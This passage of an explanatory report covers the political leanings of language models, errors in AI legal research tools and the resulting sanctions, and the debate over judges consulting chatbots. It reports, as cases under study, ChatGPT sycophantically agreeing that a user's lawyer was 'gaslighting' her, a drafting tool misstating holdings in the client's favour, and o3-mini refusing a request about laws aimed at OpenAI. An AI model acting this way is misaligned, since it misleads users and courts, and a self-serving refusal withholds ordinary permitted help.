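Political scientists usually rank justices by Martin-Quinn scores, which estimate each justice's ideology year by year from votes alone (*Legal and Political Stance Detection of SCOTUS Language*, 2022). No study seems to have assigned Martin-Quinn scores to models, but Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues used a similar technique in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025, since updated to include models from 2026). They told 40 models to act as a Supreme Court justice and choose a side in 1,749 cases decided from 2006 to 2026. They then combined the answers with the votes of 16 real justices, which were available for 1,444 of the cases.

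The technique gives every voter a position on a line, θ, and gives every case two numbers of its own. In its standard form, the probability that voter i chooses a particular side in case j is

P = Φ(βⱼθᵢ − αⱼ)

Here Φ converts any number into a probability, αⱼ reflects how readily voters in general reject that side, and βⱼ reflects how sharply the case divides the two ends of the line. In a unanimous case βⱼ is close to zero, so the case provides little information about anyone's position. The software estimates the values that best fit all the votes. Aldahoul and colleagues fixed the direction of the line by placing Antonin Scalia on the right and Ruth Bader Ginsburg on the left.

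Every plotted model fell to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy. GPT-5.4 Mini, Qwen 3.5 35B and a few others were nearest the centre, while the most liberal models were further left than Ketanji Brown Jackson. But most models agreed with Democratic and Republican appointees at similar rates, because so many cases end in unanimous or nearly unanimous decisions. The gap between models and conservative justices therefore comes from a minority of cases.

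Memory of the rulings probably doesn't explain the result. Roberts has voted with the majority in most divided cases, so a model that recited the outcomes would have scored close to him. If some models remembered some rulings, the scale may understate how far left they lean.

The exact positions are less reliable. Llama 3.2 1B is among the models beyond Jackson, but its position may be mostly noise, because it is by far the smallest model and the only one whose choices depended heavily on the order of the options. The scale also puts Neil Gorsuch, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett closer to the centre than Roberts, although most observers consider Roberts no more conservative than they are.

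A model's position on this line does not show its method of interpretation. A model could be on the left because it reads the Constitution as a living document, because it follows precedents that the Roberts Court has cut back, or because it prefers the outcomes liberals prefer. Written opinions might distinguish these reasons, but the models could answer only "Side A", "Side B" or "Neither". Even with full opinions, LePhilBench's annotators found conservatism hard to label.

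Compared with members of Congress, most of the same models were moderate on the main partisan dimension. But on 46 survey questions about policy, every model fell on the Democratic side, and about half of their positions on individual issues were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's. The lean was strongest on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare, and weaker on gun control, immigration and taxes. A researcher who tested legal answers for political slant using only Second Amendment cases might therefore miss it.

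### Training text or tuning

Aldahoul and colleagues also disagree with Xu and colleagues, who trace the slant to the text used in models' initial training. Aldahoul's team gave the policy questions to three models before and after developers tuned them to answer users. Before tuning, most scores were near the political centre. Afterwards, all three models had moved left, close to the average strong Democrat. The team concludes that tuning introduces or greatly amplifies the slant.

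The two findings can both hold because correlation ignores overall level. If tuning made a model more liberal by the same amount on every issue, its correlation with its training text would not change. The web text could determine which issues a model is relatively liberal on, while tuning could determine how liberal it is overall. Xu and colleagues looked for traces of OLMo's tuning data in its answers and found no significant correlation, but the two tuning datasets contained relevant documents for only 15 and 10 of the 32 cases. This matters to lawyers because a developer can change the tuning from one version to the next, so a measured slant may not last.

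### Whether the slant reaches statements of law

No published study seems to have shown that a model's political slant makes it misstate current doctrine. Showing this would require asking the same model for its opinion and for the law on the same issues, then checking whether its legal errors favour the same side as its opinions.

The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a related May 2026 study by the company Forum AI, which scored chatbot answers for accuracy and bias. Nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while those from Grok mostly leaned right. It is unclear from the article whether the factual errors favored one side, and the questions covered news rather than legal doctrine.

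*Poli-Bias* (2026) tests for slant in legal reasoning about international conflicts by swapping the country in an otherwise identical scenario. A model might cite a specific rule of international law against one state but mention only vague "legal concerns" about another. Both answers could be accurate and still give a reader different impressions of the law. For some models, though, much of the difference arose because they refused the task or rejected its premise for only one of the two countries.

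Assigning a model a political ideology in its prompt can affect its legal judgements. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), models judged defendants more severely when playing conservative jurors than when playing liberal ones. However, the models were following an instruction, and a juror's severity is a matter of judgement.

By contrast, models mostly followed the law in experiments that supplied it. GPT-5 applied Kansas's cap on damages whenever the case file required it, even for a badly injured passenger, and Katz and Zamir's models largely set justice aside when told to follow the law. A model can evidently hold liberal positions on policy and still apply a rule that liberals dislike. But neither experiment measured the models' politics, and because both supplied the rule, they didn't test a model working from memory on a contested subject, where slant seems most likely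 to matter.

The 32 cases could be used for a first test of whether a model's slant affects its accuracy about the law. A researcher would ask for the model's opinion on each case, as Xu and colleagues did, and then separately ask which rule a court must apply today. Suppose the model disagrees with current law in 12 cases and misstates the law in 4 of them, but misstates it in only 1 of the 20 cases where it agrees. That would suggest slant affects accuracy, but if the five errors were spread at random over the 32 cases, at least four would fall among the 12 about 5% of the time. The researcher would also have to match the two groups of cases by the date of the last change in the law, as in the church-state test.

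## Legal research products: wrong doctrine and who answers for it

When a brief misstates the law, the court holds the lawyer who signed it responsible, whether the software behind it was out of date, politically slanted or just wrong. Many US lawyers do their research with AI products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate the market. Researchers have found these products presenting abandoned doctrine as current law, although they search a legal database before answering and so should be less likely to make this mistake than a chatbot working from memory.

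### How a genuine but overruled case gets into an answer

The search software in a research product converts the question into numbers that represent its meaning and looks for documents with similar numbers. It therefore ranks documents highly when they resemble the question, which has little to do with their legal authority. A lawyer who asks about the "undue burden" test for abortion laws will get opinions that discuss the test at length, most of them from the thirty years when it was the law.

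Lawyers check whether a case is still good law by looking at the warning symbols in a citator, such as LexisNexis's Shepard's or Thomson Reuters' KeyCite. A red flag in KeyCite means that the case is no longer good law on at least one point, so the lawyer has to read further to find out which. Designers of legal research products can also use the symbols to keep overruled cases out of answers. But the symbols apply only to cases, so an answer can still misstate the law even if every case it cites is sound.

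### The 2024 test of three products

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested legal research products with 202 questions. The researchers registered the questions publicly in March 2024, before the main test, so that they could not later pick the ones the products got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam practice material. Seventy had answers that depended on place or time, for instance because appeals courts disagreed or a court had overturned a case. Twenty-two contained a mistaken premise, and thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

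The products were Lexis+ AI and two owned by Thomson Reuters, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by the company's own lawyers, not cases or statutes.

The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it made a false statement or cited a source for a claim the source did not support. An accurate answer had to be correct and cite valid authority. An answer was incomplete if the product refused to respond or stated the law correctly without a citation. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true at most in the sense that the links led to real documents. The researchers point out that a product could meet that standard by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question.

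| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without retrieval. Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate mainly because it so often failed to give a full answer. When incomplete answers are excluded, both Thomson Reuters products hallucinated in more than 40% of the rest, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they contained more statements that could be wrong. The rates do not measure how often working lawyers get a bad answer, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult questions.

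Outdated law was probably a small part of the problem. The study's category "inapplicable authority" covers errors in which a product relied on a source from the wrong jurisdiction, court or statute, or on an overruled case. Such errors contributed to between 23% and 38% of each product's hallucinations, or roughly 12 to 15 of 202 answers, and overruled cases can account for only some of those. Misreading was more common in Westlaw's tool, which several times reported the opposite of what a court had held.

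The products sometimes handled changed law well. When asked about a patent-law test that the Supreme Court had loosened in 2007, Westlaw's tool described the newer decision. Lexis+ AI identified an old reading of a filing deadline in a question and cited the statute as Congress had since amended it.

### The *Casey* answer

Before the main test, the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about the constitutional standard for abortion restrictions. It gave the undue-burden test from *Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in *Dobbs* more than a year earlier. The correct answer was rational basis review, under which a court upholds a restriction that is rationally connected to a legitimate purpose.

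Lexis+ AI gave a wrong answer and linked it to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned and that Shepard's marked with a positive symbol. The model had taken the rule from a passage in *Reynolds* that described *Casey*. The symbol for *Reynolds* didn't show whether *Casey* was still the law, so a lawyer who clicked the link could have been wrongly reassured.

The table's figures exclude that trial, but Ask Practical Law AI made the same mistake in the main test. When asked "When does the undue burden standard apply in abortion cases?", it answered that the standard applies to state regulations of abortion before viability. It cited three of the company's articles. All three discuss the reversal of *Roe* and *Casey*, and one has "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

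Both answers favour abortion rights, but they are poor evidence of a leaning. Lexis+ AI relied on an outdated description. Ask Practical Law AI gave the old rule even though it had the current law available. Errors like this across many questions might suggest a leaning, but with only one question, the wording is a simpler explanation, because "when does it apply" assumes that the standard still applies somewhere. Magesh and colleagues did not record which political side or theory of interpretation each error favoured, so their results cannot show whether the products have a leaning.

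Westlaw's tool had a different fault. It repeatedly stated rules from overruled or reversed cases without citing those cases. One answer included a limit on some courts' power to decide a whole dispute. The wording appeared only in a 2003 Missouri opinion further down the screen, and the state's highest court had rejected that opinion on this point in 2004. The researchers suspect that the product writes its text first, adds citations afterwards and leaves out any case with a red flag. If so, the citator's flags led the tool to omit the lawyer's best clue that the statement was wrong.

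The answer key for such a test also goes out of date. The product Ask Practical Law AI answered that people under domestic-violence restraining orders could be barred from buying a gun in the Fifth Circuit. The researchers marked this wrong in spring 2024 because the Fifth Circuit had struck down the federal law that disarmed such people. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2024. A grader today would probably mark the same answer right, even though the product had misread its source.

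### Where the products stand in late 2026

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters disputed the findings. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the test predates Protégé, which LexisNexis released in January 2025, and CoCounsel Legal, which Thomson Reuters released that August. Thomson Reuters said its internal tests had found a lower rate of hallucination, but it has not published the data.

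The most encouraging newer result comes from Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), which put 200 questions about US law to ChatGPT, three specialised products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), and lawyers doing the research by hand. According to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), the four AI products scored within four points of one another. Alexi reports that its product was accurate on 80% of the questions and the lawyers on 71%. However, Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders were missing, so the test did not cover the products most lawyers can already use through their research subscriptions.

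Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested the market leaders in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, though on statutes instead of precedents. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in the fifty states, such as whether a state lets people collect benefits while starting a business. Westlaw's survey tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the provisions that existed, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the provisions, so a lawyer relying on it would often have wrongly told a client that a state had no such law.

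The researchers' own tool, STARA, scored 83%. Some of its apparent errors were omissions in the government survey used as the answer key, and correcting these raised its score to 92%. Afane and colleagues did not make the same corrections for the commercial tools, so 83% is the fairer figure to compare with theirs. They also had to shorten the background to each question for Westlaw's tool, which accepted only 300 characters.

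No independent test seems to have measured how often CoCounsel or Protégé presents an overruled case as good law. The underlying models have improved a great deal since 2024, so the error rates in the Magesh study probably overstate how often today's products are wrong. Lawyers deciding how much to trust these products have no newer public figures to use instead.

### What a lawyer owes the court and the client

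Most states base their rules for lawyers on the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA). Rule 1.1 requires competence, which includes keeping up with changes in the law and in relevant technology. Rule 3.3, on candour towards the court, forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of law. It also requires them to disclose authority from the controlling jurisdiction that they know is directly against their client's position, if the other side has not disclosed it. Rule 3.1 allows lawyers to argue in good faith for changing or reversing existing law.

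Together, these rules allow a lawyer to defend almost any theory of interpretation but not to present it as the law when it is not. A clinic's lawyer may write that *Dobbs* misread the Fourteenth Amendment and that the Supreme Court should restore *Casey*, but not that the undue-burden test governs the federal claim. The argument against *Dobbs* will fail in a trial court, because the judge must follow *Dobbs*, but raising it there preserves it for appeal. If a research product drafted that argument without mentioning *Dobbs*, a lawyer who filed the draft would break the rules, even though the position itself is legitimate.

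The duty to disclose adverse authority under Rule 3.3 covers only authority the lawyer knows about. A lawyer who cited *Casey* because a product did, without checking it, may not have broken that duty, but would almost certainly have fallen short on competence. In federal civil cases, anyone who signs a filing also certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that they made a reasonable inquiry into the law.

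The ABA applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do, but they do not have to be experts in the technology. How much checking they must do depends on the tool and the task. Before using the tool's output in a court filing, they must review it and correct errors, including misstatements of law and missing controlling authority. The opinion also covers confidentiality, supervision and fees.

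ABA formal opinions are advisory. The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) carries more weight, at least in the four states the court covers. Citing the Magesh study, the court tells lawyers to check the accuracy of every citation they present, even when the tool comes from a trusted legal publisher. It also suggests that lawyers consider whether to tell clients about their use of AI, adopt firm-wide policies and follow local guidance, which an ABA task force collected in a 2025 report.

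Checking all of a product's output takes time that the product is supposed to save. Magesh and colleagues describe this as a choice between losing much of the efficiency and using a tool without knowing its risks. The tradeoff is less severe if a lawyer uses the product to find cases and then reads them, as they also recommend. It is hardest to avoid when the product drafts the whole brief.

### Why an overruled case is harder to catch than an invented one

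In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known case of invented citations, a New York lawyer filed ten fictitious cases that ChatGPT had supplied. Anyone who looked them up would have found that they did not exist. That check would not have caught an error that Lexis+ AI made in the Magesh study. In an answer about a driver who cannot produce identification, it said that police may make a limited search of the car for documents, a rule from the California case *Arturo D.*, and cited *People v. Lopez* (2019) in support. *Lopez* is real and discusses *Arturo D.*, but it overruled that case.

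A prosecutor who pastes that answer into a brief will find the error only by running a citator on *Arturo D.* or by reading *Lopez*. Simply looking up *Lopez* reveals no problem, and a citator should not flag it, because it is the newer decision. If the product had cited *Arturo D.* directly, a citator would reveal the error, but reading the opinion would not.

| Check | Invented case | Overruled case | Good case cited for a rule it rejected |
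|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the citation | Reveals the error | Nothing wrong | Nothing wrong |
| Run a citator on the cited case | Not needed | Reveals the error | Nothing wrong |
| Read the cited opinion | Not needed | Nothing wrong | Reveals the error |

The *Casey* answer might have passed all three checks. *Reynolds* exists, it had a positive symbol, and its description of the undue-burden test matched the model's answer. To catch the error, a lawyer had to check the case *Reynolds* relied on or already know about *Dobbs*. Most lawyers know about *Dobbs*, but far fewer would recognise a change in the rules for searching cars in California.

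### Sanctions for invented cases and for misstated law

The French lawyer Damien Charlotin maintains a database of court decisions that discuss AI errors in filings. It listed 1,058 US cases at the start of June 2026, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). By 10 October it listed 1,492 US cases and 2,184 worldwide, according to the software company Vaquill (2026).

Invented cases have drawn most of the attention. In *Mata*, the court fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023 (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*, 2026). In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), the Sixth Circuit sanctioned two Tennessee lawyers whose briefs contained more than 24 fake citations. The lawyers had also misdescribed the trial court's order and cited sources that did not support their claims (Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog, *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*,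 2026).

*Farris* is the clearer example of misstated law, because every authority in the briefs was real. Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer in Kentucky, was appealing an increase in his client's sentence for a leading role in drug trafficking. A staff member uploaded documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft, which Howe then worked on for six hours. The judges became suspicious partly because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources. The brief also stated that the court had reversed a similar increase in a 2013 case, when the court had upheld it, and that there was no evidence the defendant in a 2002 case had supervised anyone, although that defendant had conceded doing so.

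Howe admitted that he had not checked the draft properly. The court held that citing genuine cases did not excuse him. It removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline, the first such trouble in his forty-year career. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

Both misreported holdings favoured Howe's client. One would expect this from a tool drafting an argument for one side, and it has nothing to do with originalism or any other theory. It does suggest that a product's errors may favour the client whose brief it is drafting, which makes them harder for that client's lawyer to notice.

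None of these three cases involved overruled precedent, but Charlotin's database has a label for it. Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre, describes the database's categories as fabricated cases, false quotations or misrepresentations of real cases, and reliance on overturned cases. An entry can have more than one label. The entry for a November 2025 decision in Colorado lists four fabricated cases, four misrepresented ones and "Outdated Advice".

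The database can include only errors that a judge noticed and connected with AI, so a low count of outdated cases would not show that the error is rare. A nonexistent case strongly suggests that someone used a chatbot, but lawyers were citing overruled cases long before chatbots existed, and a judge who spots one may just correct it.

### What a client would have to prove

Sanctions punish a lawyer for what they told the court, but do not compensate the client. To be compensated, the client usually has to bring a malpractice claim and prove that the lawyer owed them a duty of care, that the lawyer breached it, and that the breach caused a measurable loss.

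Suppose a school district asks its lawyer in 2026 whether it must stop a football coach from praying on the field after games. The lawyer consults a research product, which applies the endorsement test and returns the answer yes. The lawyer passes this on, the district suspends the coach, and he sues and wins under *Kennedy*. The district has to reinstate him and pay his legal fees.

Duty is easy to prove because the district was a client. Breach is probably easy to prove too. A reasonably careful lawyer could have used the product but would have checked whether the test was still good law, and *Kennedy* was four years old and well known. The district would usually need another lawyer to testify about what a careful lawyer would have done.

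Causation is harder to prove, because the district must show that it would have left the coach alone if it had received the correct advice. If board members had written to each other that they wanted him gone whatever the law said, the claim would probably fail. The loss would be the coach's legal fees, any damages and the cost of defending the suit, but not the salary that the district would have paid him anyway.

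If a lawyer makes the same mistake in a brief, citing an overruled case for an argument that would have lost anyway, the client may suffer only embarrassment and perhaps delay. Outdated doctrine is most dangerous in advice, because no opposing lawyer or judge will read the advice before the client acts on it.

The claim also becomes much weaker if the law is unsettled. Courts in many states do not hold a lawyer liable for an informed judgement on a point that reasonable lawyers dispute. A lawyer who researched the conflict over classroom displays of the Ten Commandments and advised an Arkansas school board that *Stone* still binds lower courts would probably not be liable, even if the Supreme Court later disagreed. Liability would be more likely if the lawyer had copied that conclusion from a product without learning that courts were divided, because the lawyer would not have made an informed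 judgement.

The prominent decisions so far concern sanctions, and none of those described here decided a malpractice claim. Lawyers' liability policies commonly cover negligent advice but exclude fines and sanctions, so an insurer might pay the school district's loss but would probably not have paid the fine in *Mata*.

The companies that sell these products could also face claims. Magesh and colleagues suggest that a provider risks liability for false advertising if it overstates its product's reliability, and may be liable for negligence if it releases a product with known defects. They mention a Canadian airline that was held responsible for false information from its chatbot. But an airline's customer has little reason to doubt what the airline says about its own fares, whereas a lawyer has a professional duty to check, which a provider would certainly raise in its defence.

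### People without lawyers and the *Nippon Life* suit

About 60% of the US cases in Charlotin's database in June 2026 involved people representing themselves, according to the UNC Law Library. Many more use AI without attracting a judge's attention. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies that detected signs of AI writing in over 18% of filings by self-represented litigants. These litigants are less likely than lawyers to have a citator or to know that they need one. Rule 11 applies to them too, and if a chatbot misleads them, they have no lawyer to sue.

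*Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation* is about whether the developer should be held responsible instead, although the plaintiff is the user's opponent, not the user. According to the insurer, Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening it, and he told her the release she had signed prevented this. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had been "gaslighting" her, and it replied that he had. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to try to reopen the case. The insurer says she produced more than 60 filings across two lawsuits, including one with an invented citation.

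The insurer sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago, as Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) reported in March. It claims that OpenAI interfered with the settlement, aided Dela Torre's abuse of the legal process, and practised law without a licence. Illinois has a 1917 statute that bars corporations from providing legal services, but the insurer relied on an older one written for unlicensed individuals. Kalish considers the 1917 statute the more obvious fit.

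OpenAI asked the court in May to dismiss the suit. It argues that people who misuse ChatGPT are responsible, and that the software predicts text and cannot have the knowledge or intent required for the claims about the settlement and the abuse of process. It also describes ChatGPT as a helpful tool that widens access to justice. The insurer replies that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a company is responsible for its products. The insurer also alleges that OpenAI showed the necessary intent in how it trained the model, and that OpenAI knew about the chats because it monitors them.

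OpenAI's two positions are compatible, despite Kalish's accusation of inconsistency, because a legal handbook can help people without intending anything. The handbook comparison is weaker on the licensing claim, because a handbook does not read a person's letters from their lawyer and draft a motion for them. The case was still pending when Kalish wrote about it on 9 October 2026.

If the allegations are true, ChatGPT's main error seems to have been sycophancy, siding with a user who asked a leading question, rather than outdated doctrine. A model with perfect knowledge of Illinois law could have made the same error.

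### Claims about a tool's leaning

None of these disputes, from *Mata* to *Nippon Life*, rests on a tool's interpretive leaning. If a leaning caused a product to misstate binding law, a client could sue over the misstatement and would rarely need to prove the leaning behind it.

If the leaning affected only open questions, the client would have little to complain about in any single answer. Suppose a product gave an originalist analysis with accurate citations every time a lawyer asked about presidential power. The lawyer could check every cited case, as *Farris* requires, and still miss that the product consistently left out the other side's best arguments. A client who lost because of this would have to show that a careful lawyer would have found those arguments and that they would have changed the result.

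A customer would have a more direct claim against the provider if the provider had advertised the product as neutral between theories of interpretation and the customer could prove otherwise. In the advertising that Magesh and colleagues criticised, providers promised reliable citations but did not claim neutrality.

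## Should a model state current law or stay neutral between doctrines?

Before advertising a legal product as neutral, a company would have to decide how the product should answer. The model could state binding law by default, set out competing readings without endorsing any, or apply the method of interpretation the user names. Some critics think nobody should use a model to interpret law at all. Supporters of these four positions disagree less than they seem to, because they often have different questions and users in mind.

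### State the binding law

Most people who ask a legal question want to know what they may do and how a court would respond. A same-sex couple who ask whether a county clerk can refuse them a marriage licence need to know that *Obergefell* binds the clerk, and a comparison of originalism with living constitutionalism would not help them. A lawyer can also easily check whether a model has stated *Obergefell* correctly, but there is no agreed way to check whether it has given two theories their due weight.

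Stating the law does not require agreeing with it. When the Eleventh Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, decided *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, the result depended on an Alabama statute about insurance applications. Judge Kevin Newsom thought the statute made an application part of the policy only if the policy included it, but Alabama's highest court had read the statute to cover every application. Newsom explained his reading in a footnote but followed the state court's, because "we're stuck with that interpretation, even if erroneous". A model could likewise explain an objection to a disputed precedent and still state the precedent as current law.

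A model that states current law by default will often tell users that the conservative position is the law, because the Supreme Court has a conservative majority. One objection is that this covertly takes sides, but the same model would have reported *Roe* until June 2022 and *Humphrey's* until June 2026, so its answers would follow the courts in either direction. A more serious problem is that many questions have no binding answer. A model instructed to always state the law might invent a rule, or present one region's leading case as the law of the whole country. The default therefore works only if the model also reports when the courts have not settled a question.

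### Set out the readings and endorse none

Neutrality is more attractive on open questions. If informed judges disagree, a model that favors one side would give the same answer to millions of people, few of whom could tell that it was disputed.

Newsom printed a neutral answer like this in the appendix to his Eleventh Circuit opinion. He had asked two chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline is "landscaping". ChatGPT's answer was that it could be. Google's Bard, since replaced by Gemini, gave a broad definition that covered the trampoline and a narrower one, about plants, that did not. Its response presented the choice between them as a matter of opinion, with no right or wrong answer.

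A court has to choose, however, and in insurance law even Bard's answer could favour one side. Courts commonly interpret an ambiguous term against the insurer that wrote the policy, so a judge who accepted both definitions as reasonable might rule for the policyholder.

Neutrality is most harmful when the law is settled. A model that presented *Casey* and *Dobbs* as two views of the federal abortion standard would be wrong, however fairly it described them. Supporters of neutrality can reply that the model should label each reading by its authority: binding, accepted by some courts, argued in a dissent, or proposed by scholars. Those labels would prevent the error, but a model that used them would be very close to stating current law by default.

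### Adopt the method the user names

A user who asks a model to apply a particular interpretive method usually has a reason. A lawyer writing for a textualist judge wants textualist arguments, and a student answering an exam question about originalism would lose marks for discussing something else. If the model follows the user's instruction, its developer also doesn't have to choose one theory for everyone.

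An instruction to follow a judicial philosophy may leave a lot undecided. Coan and Surden's two versions of originalism led the same models to opposite results on abortion, so a model told only to "be an originalist" still has to pick a version. The user may also mistake the philosophy's answer for current law. Suppose a clinic owner asks whether a living constitutionalist would consider the state's abortion ban valid. "No" is a reasonable answer, but an owner who acted on it could be prosecuted. The model can prevent this by adding that courts must follow *Dobbs* whatever a living constitutionalist thinks.

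### Keep models out of interpretation

Textualists look for the ordinary meaning of a text, or what its words conveyed to reasonable readers when it was written. Some judges and scholars hope a language model can supply this meaning as an objective fact. *Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) argues that such claims of objectivity hide choices that judges still have to make.

Textualists must choose how much context to consider. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court decided whether a 1964 ban on job discrimination "because of" sex protects gay and transgender employees. Justice Gorsuch held that it does, because an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men would not have fired a woman for the same thing. Justice Alito replied that hardly anyone in 1964 would have understood the words that way. Both justices reasoned as textualists. Pruss and Allen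 point out that no measurement can show whether the attitudes of 1964 belong to the relevant context. A judge who consults ChatGPT also chooses how much context to consider when deciding what to put in the prompt.

Judges could agree to use one prompt and one model, which would make their answers more consistent. But whoever wrote the prompt and trained the model would make the choices in the judges' place. Coan and Surden call this the law of conservation of judgment.

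Pruss and Allen also doubt that ordinary meaning is a fact to be discovered. Textualists describe the ordinary reader as hypothetical and reasonable, and deciding what is reasonable requires a value judgement. Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams tried several prompts to see whether ChatGPT could reproduce the results of a survey about which objects people consider "vehicles". Pruss and Allen object that Engel and McAdams chose the right answers in advance and then engineered a prompt to recreate them.

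Their last argument would apply even to a model that could predict exactly how the public understands a statute. A judge who adopted the model's answer would be deciding the case by opinion poll, although the Constitution gives that decision to judges.

This is a strong argument against handing a decision to a model, but Pruss and Allen accept that it doesn't rule out consulting one. They expect judges to ask models about the ordinary meaning of "vehicle" and would treat the answer as flawed evidence, no more definitive than a dictionary. But they think a judge must never ask a model whether a parent with a baby stroller broke a rule against vehicles in the park. Their doubts about the hypothetical reader seem less persuasive. They concede that ordinary meaning depends partly on how people use language, and surveys can test that part. In one survey, few people agreed with GPT-4 about the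 cracked bathtub.

Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025), in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, go further and reject models as a source of ordinary meaning, though they would let judges use them to find historical documents. Their main reason is that the tuning after a model's initial training on web text deliberately moves its language away from ordinary usage. Researchers, contract workers and other models supply the examples for this tuning. Some users noticed, for instance, that ChatGPT used "delve" far more often than Americans do. The paper traces this to data workers in Nigeria and Kenya, where the word is more common in formal English.

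Developers could also use tuning to protect their own interests. Curl and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3-mini for examples of legislation that could inspire a law aimed at companies like OpenAI, and it refused. When they asked about Anthropic instead, it suggested the EU's Digital Markets Act. One refusal does not show that OpenAI tuned the model to do this, but a judge in a case involving OpenAI would have reason to worry.

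They reject the comparison with law clerks because judges choose and supervise their clerks but have no control over a commercial model. They also think judges will defer to a model more than to a dictionary, because a model can apply a word to the facts and take a position.

### Newsom's case for consulting models

Newsom wrote his Eleventh Circuit opinion a year before these criticisms, after hours of work on the word "landscaping". Some dictionary definitions stressed plants, which would exclude walkways and lights. Others required an aesthetic purpose, which would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement. When he looked at photographs of the trampoline, he felt that it was not landscaping but could not explain why. ChatGPT's general definition covered both practical and aesthetic changes and matched his sense of the word. The court decided the case on other grounds,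 so the meaning of the word did not affect the result.

His main argument is that models train on everyday language, and he also notes that they are cheaper than surveys. He adds that a judge who publishes every prompt and answer reveals more than one who quotes a favourite dictionary, because judges rarely explain how they chose among definitions.

Newsom proposes models only as one source alongside dictionaries and other usual tools. He later thought he should have asked only for the general meaning of "landscaping", and not whether the trampoline qualified. Pruss and Allen likewise distinguish asking what "vehicle" means from asking whether a stroller is one, so the two sides largely agree on what a judge may ask but disagree about whether the answers will help. Pruss and Allen expect judges to choose whichever model or prompt gives the answer they want. Newsom replies that judges can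 already do this with dictionary definitions, and recommends trying several prompts and models and reporting the full range of results. That advice seems sound given how much rewording changed the answers in the study by Purushothama and colleagues, but readers would have to trust the judge to report everything.

Newsom's answer to the risk of manipulation is less convincing. He argues that nobody could secretly add enough text to influence a model trained on more than 400 billion words. That volume of text may stop an outsider, but the developer can change the model's behaviour through tuning, with far fewer examples. Newsom also acknowledges that a judge may need to know what a word meant in 1787 or 1868, and he hopes engineers will find a way to limit a query to a given period. Without such a limit, an originalist judge could receive a modern meaning and not notice.

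Newsom still believes, "perhaps more so with each interaction", that models can contribute, according to a blog post by the lawyers Bruno and Sarwar (2026). The debate also continues in bar journals, for example in Sandgrund's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* (2026).

### Three opinions about a dog in a hot car

In *Ross v. United States* (2025), judges on the D.C. Court of Appeals used ChatGPT to test common knowledge, not the meaning of a text. Niya Ross had left her dog in a parked car with the windows partly open in 98°F (37°C) heat. She was away for an hour and twenty minutes, though firefighters freed the dog before she returned. A trial judge convicted her of animal cruelty, but the majority reversed because the car may have been in the shade and the dog had shown no symptoms of distress.

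Judge Joshua Deahl dissented. He thought it was common knowledge that leaving a dog in such heat is harmful, and when he asked ChatGPT whether it was, it answered yes. He then asked about a German shepherd left outside for five hours at 25°F (−4°C), the facts of an older case in which the court had reversed a conviction. ChatGPT answered that it depended on several factors. Deahl thought both answers matched common sense and the law.

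The majority replied by asking ChatGPT about the car in another case, where the court had held that jurors could not simply assume a working ten-year-old Dodge was worth more than $1,000. ChatGPT valued such a car at $3,000 to $5,000, so the majority concluded that ChatGPT's confidence was a poor guide to what counts as proof. Deahl then asked whether the value was certain "beyond a reasonable doubt" and got an answer close to the court's earlier ruling, so each side had found support by choosing its question.

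Curl and colleagues describe the majority as explicitly rejecting ChatGPT as a guide to common knowledge, but the majority only expressed doubts, in a footnote. Deahl shared those doubts, writing that ChatGPT is "definitely not" a good proxy for common knowledge, since it can also name the forty-first element, niobium. Judge John Howard joined the majority and wrote separately to approve of how both colleagues had used the tool, because neither had delegated the decision to it. He worried about bias and about confidentiality, since a judge who uploads a draft opinion might reveal the result early.

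### One question from four users

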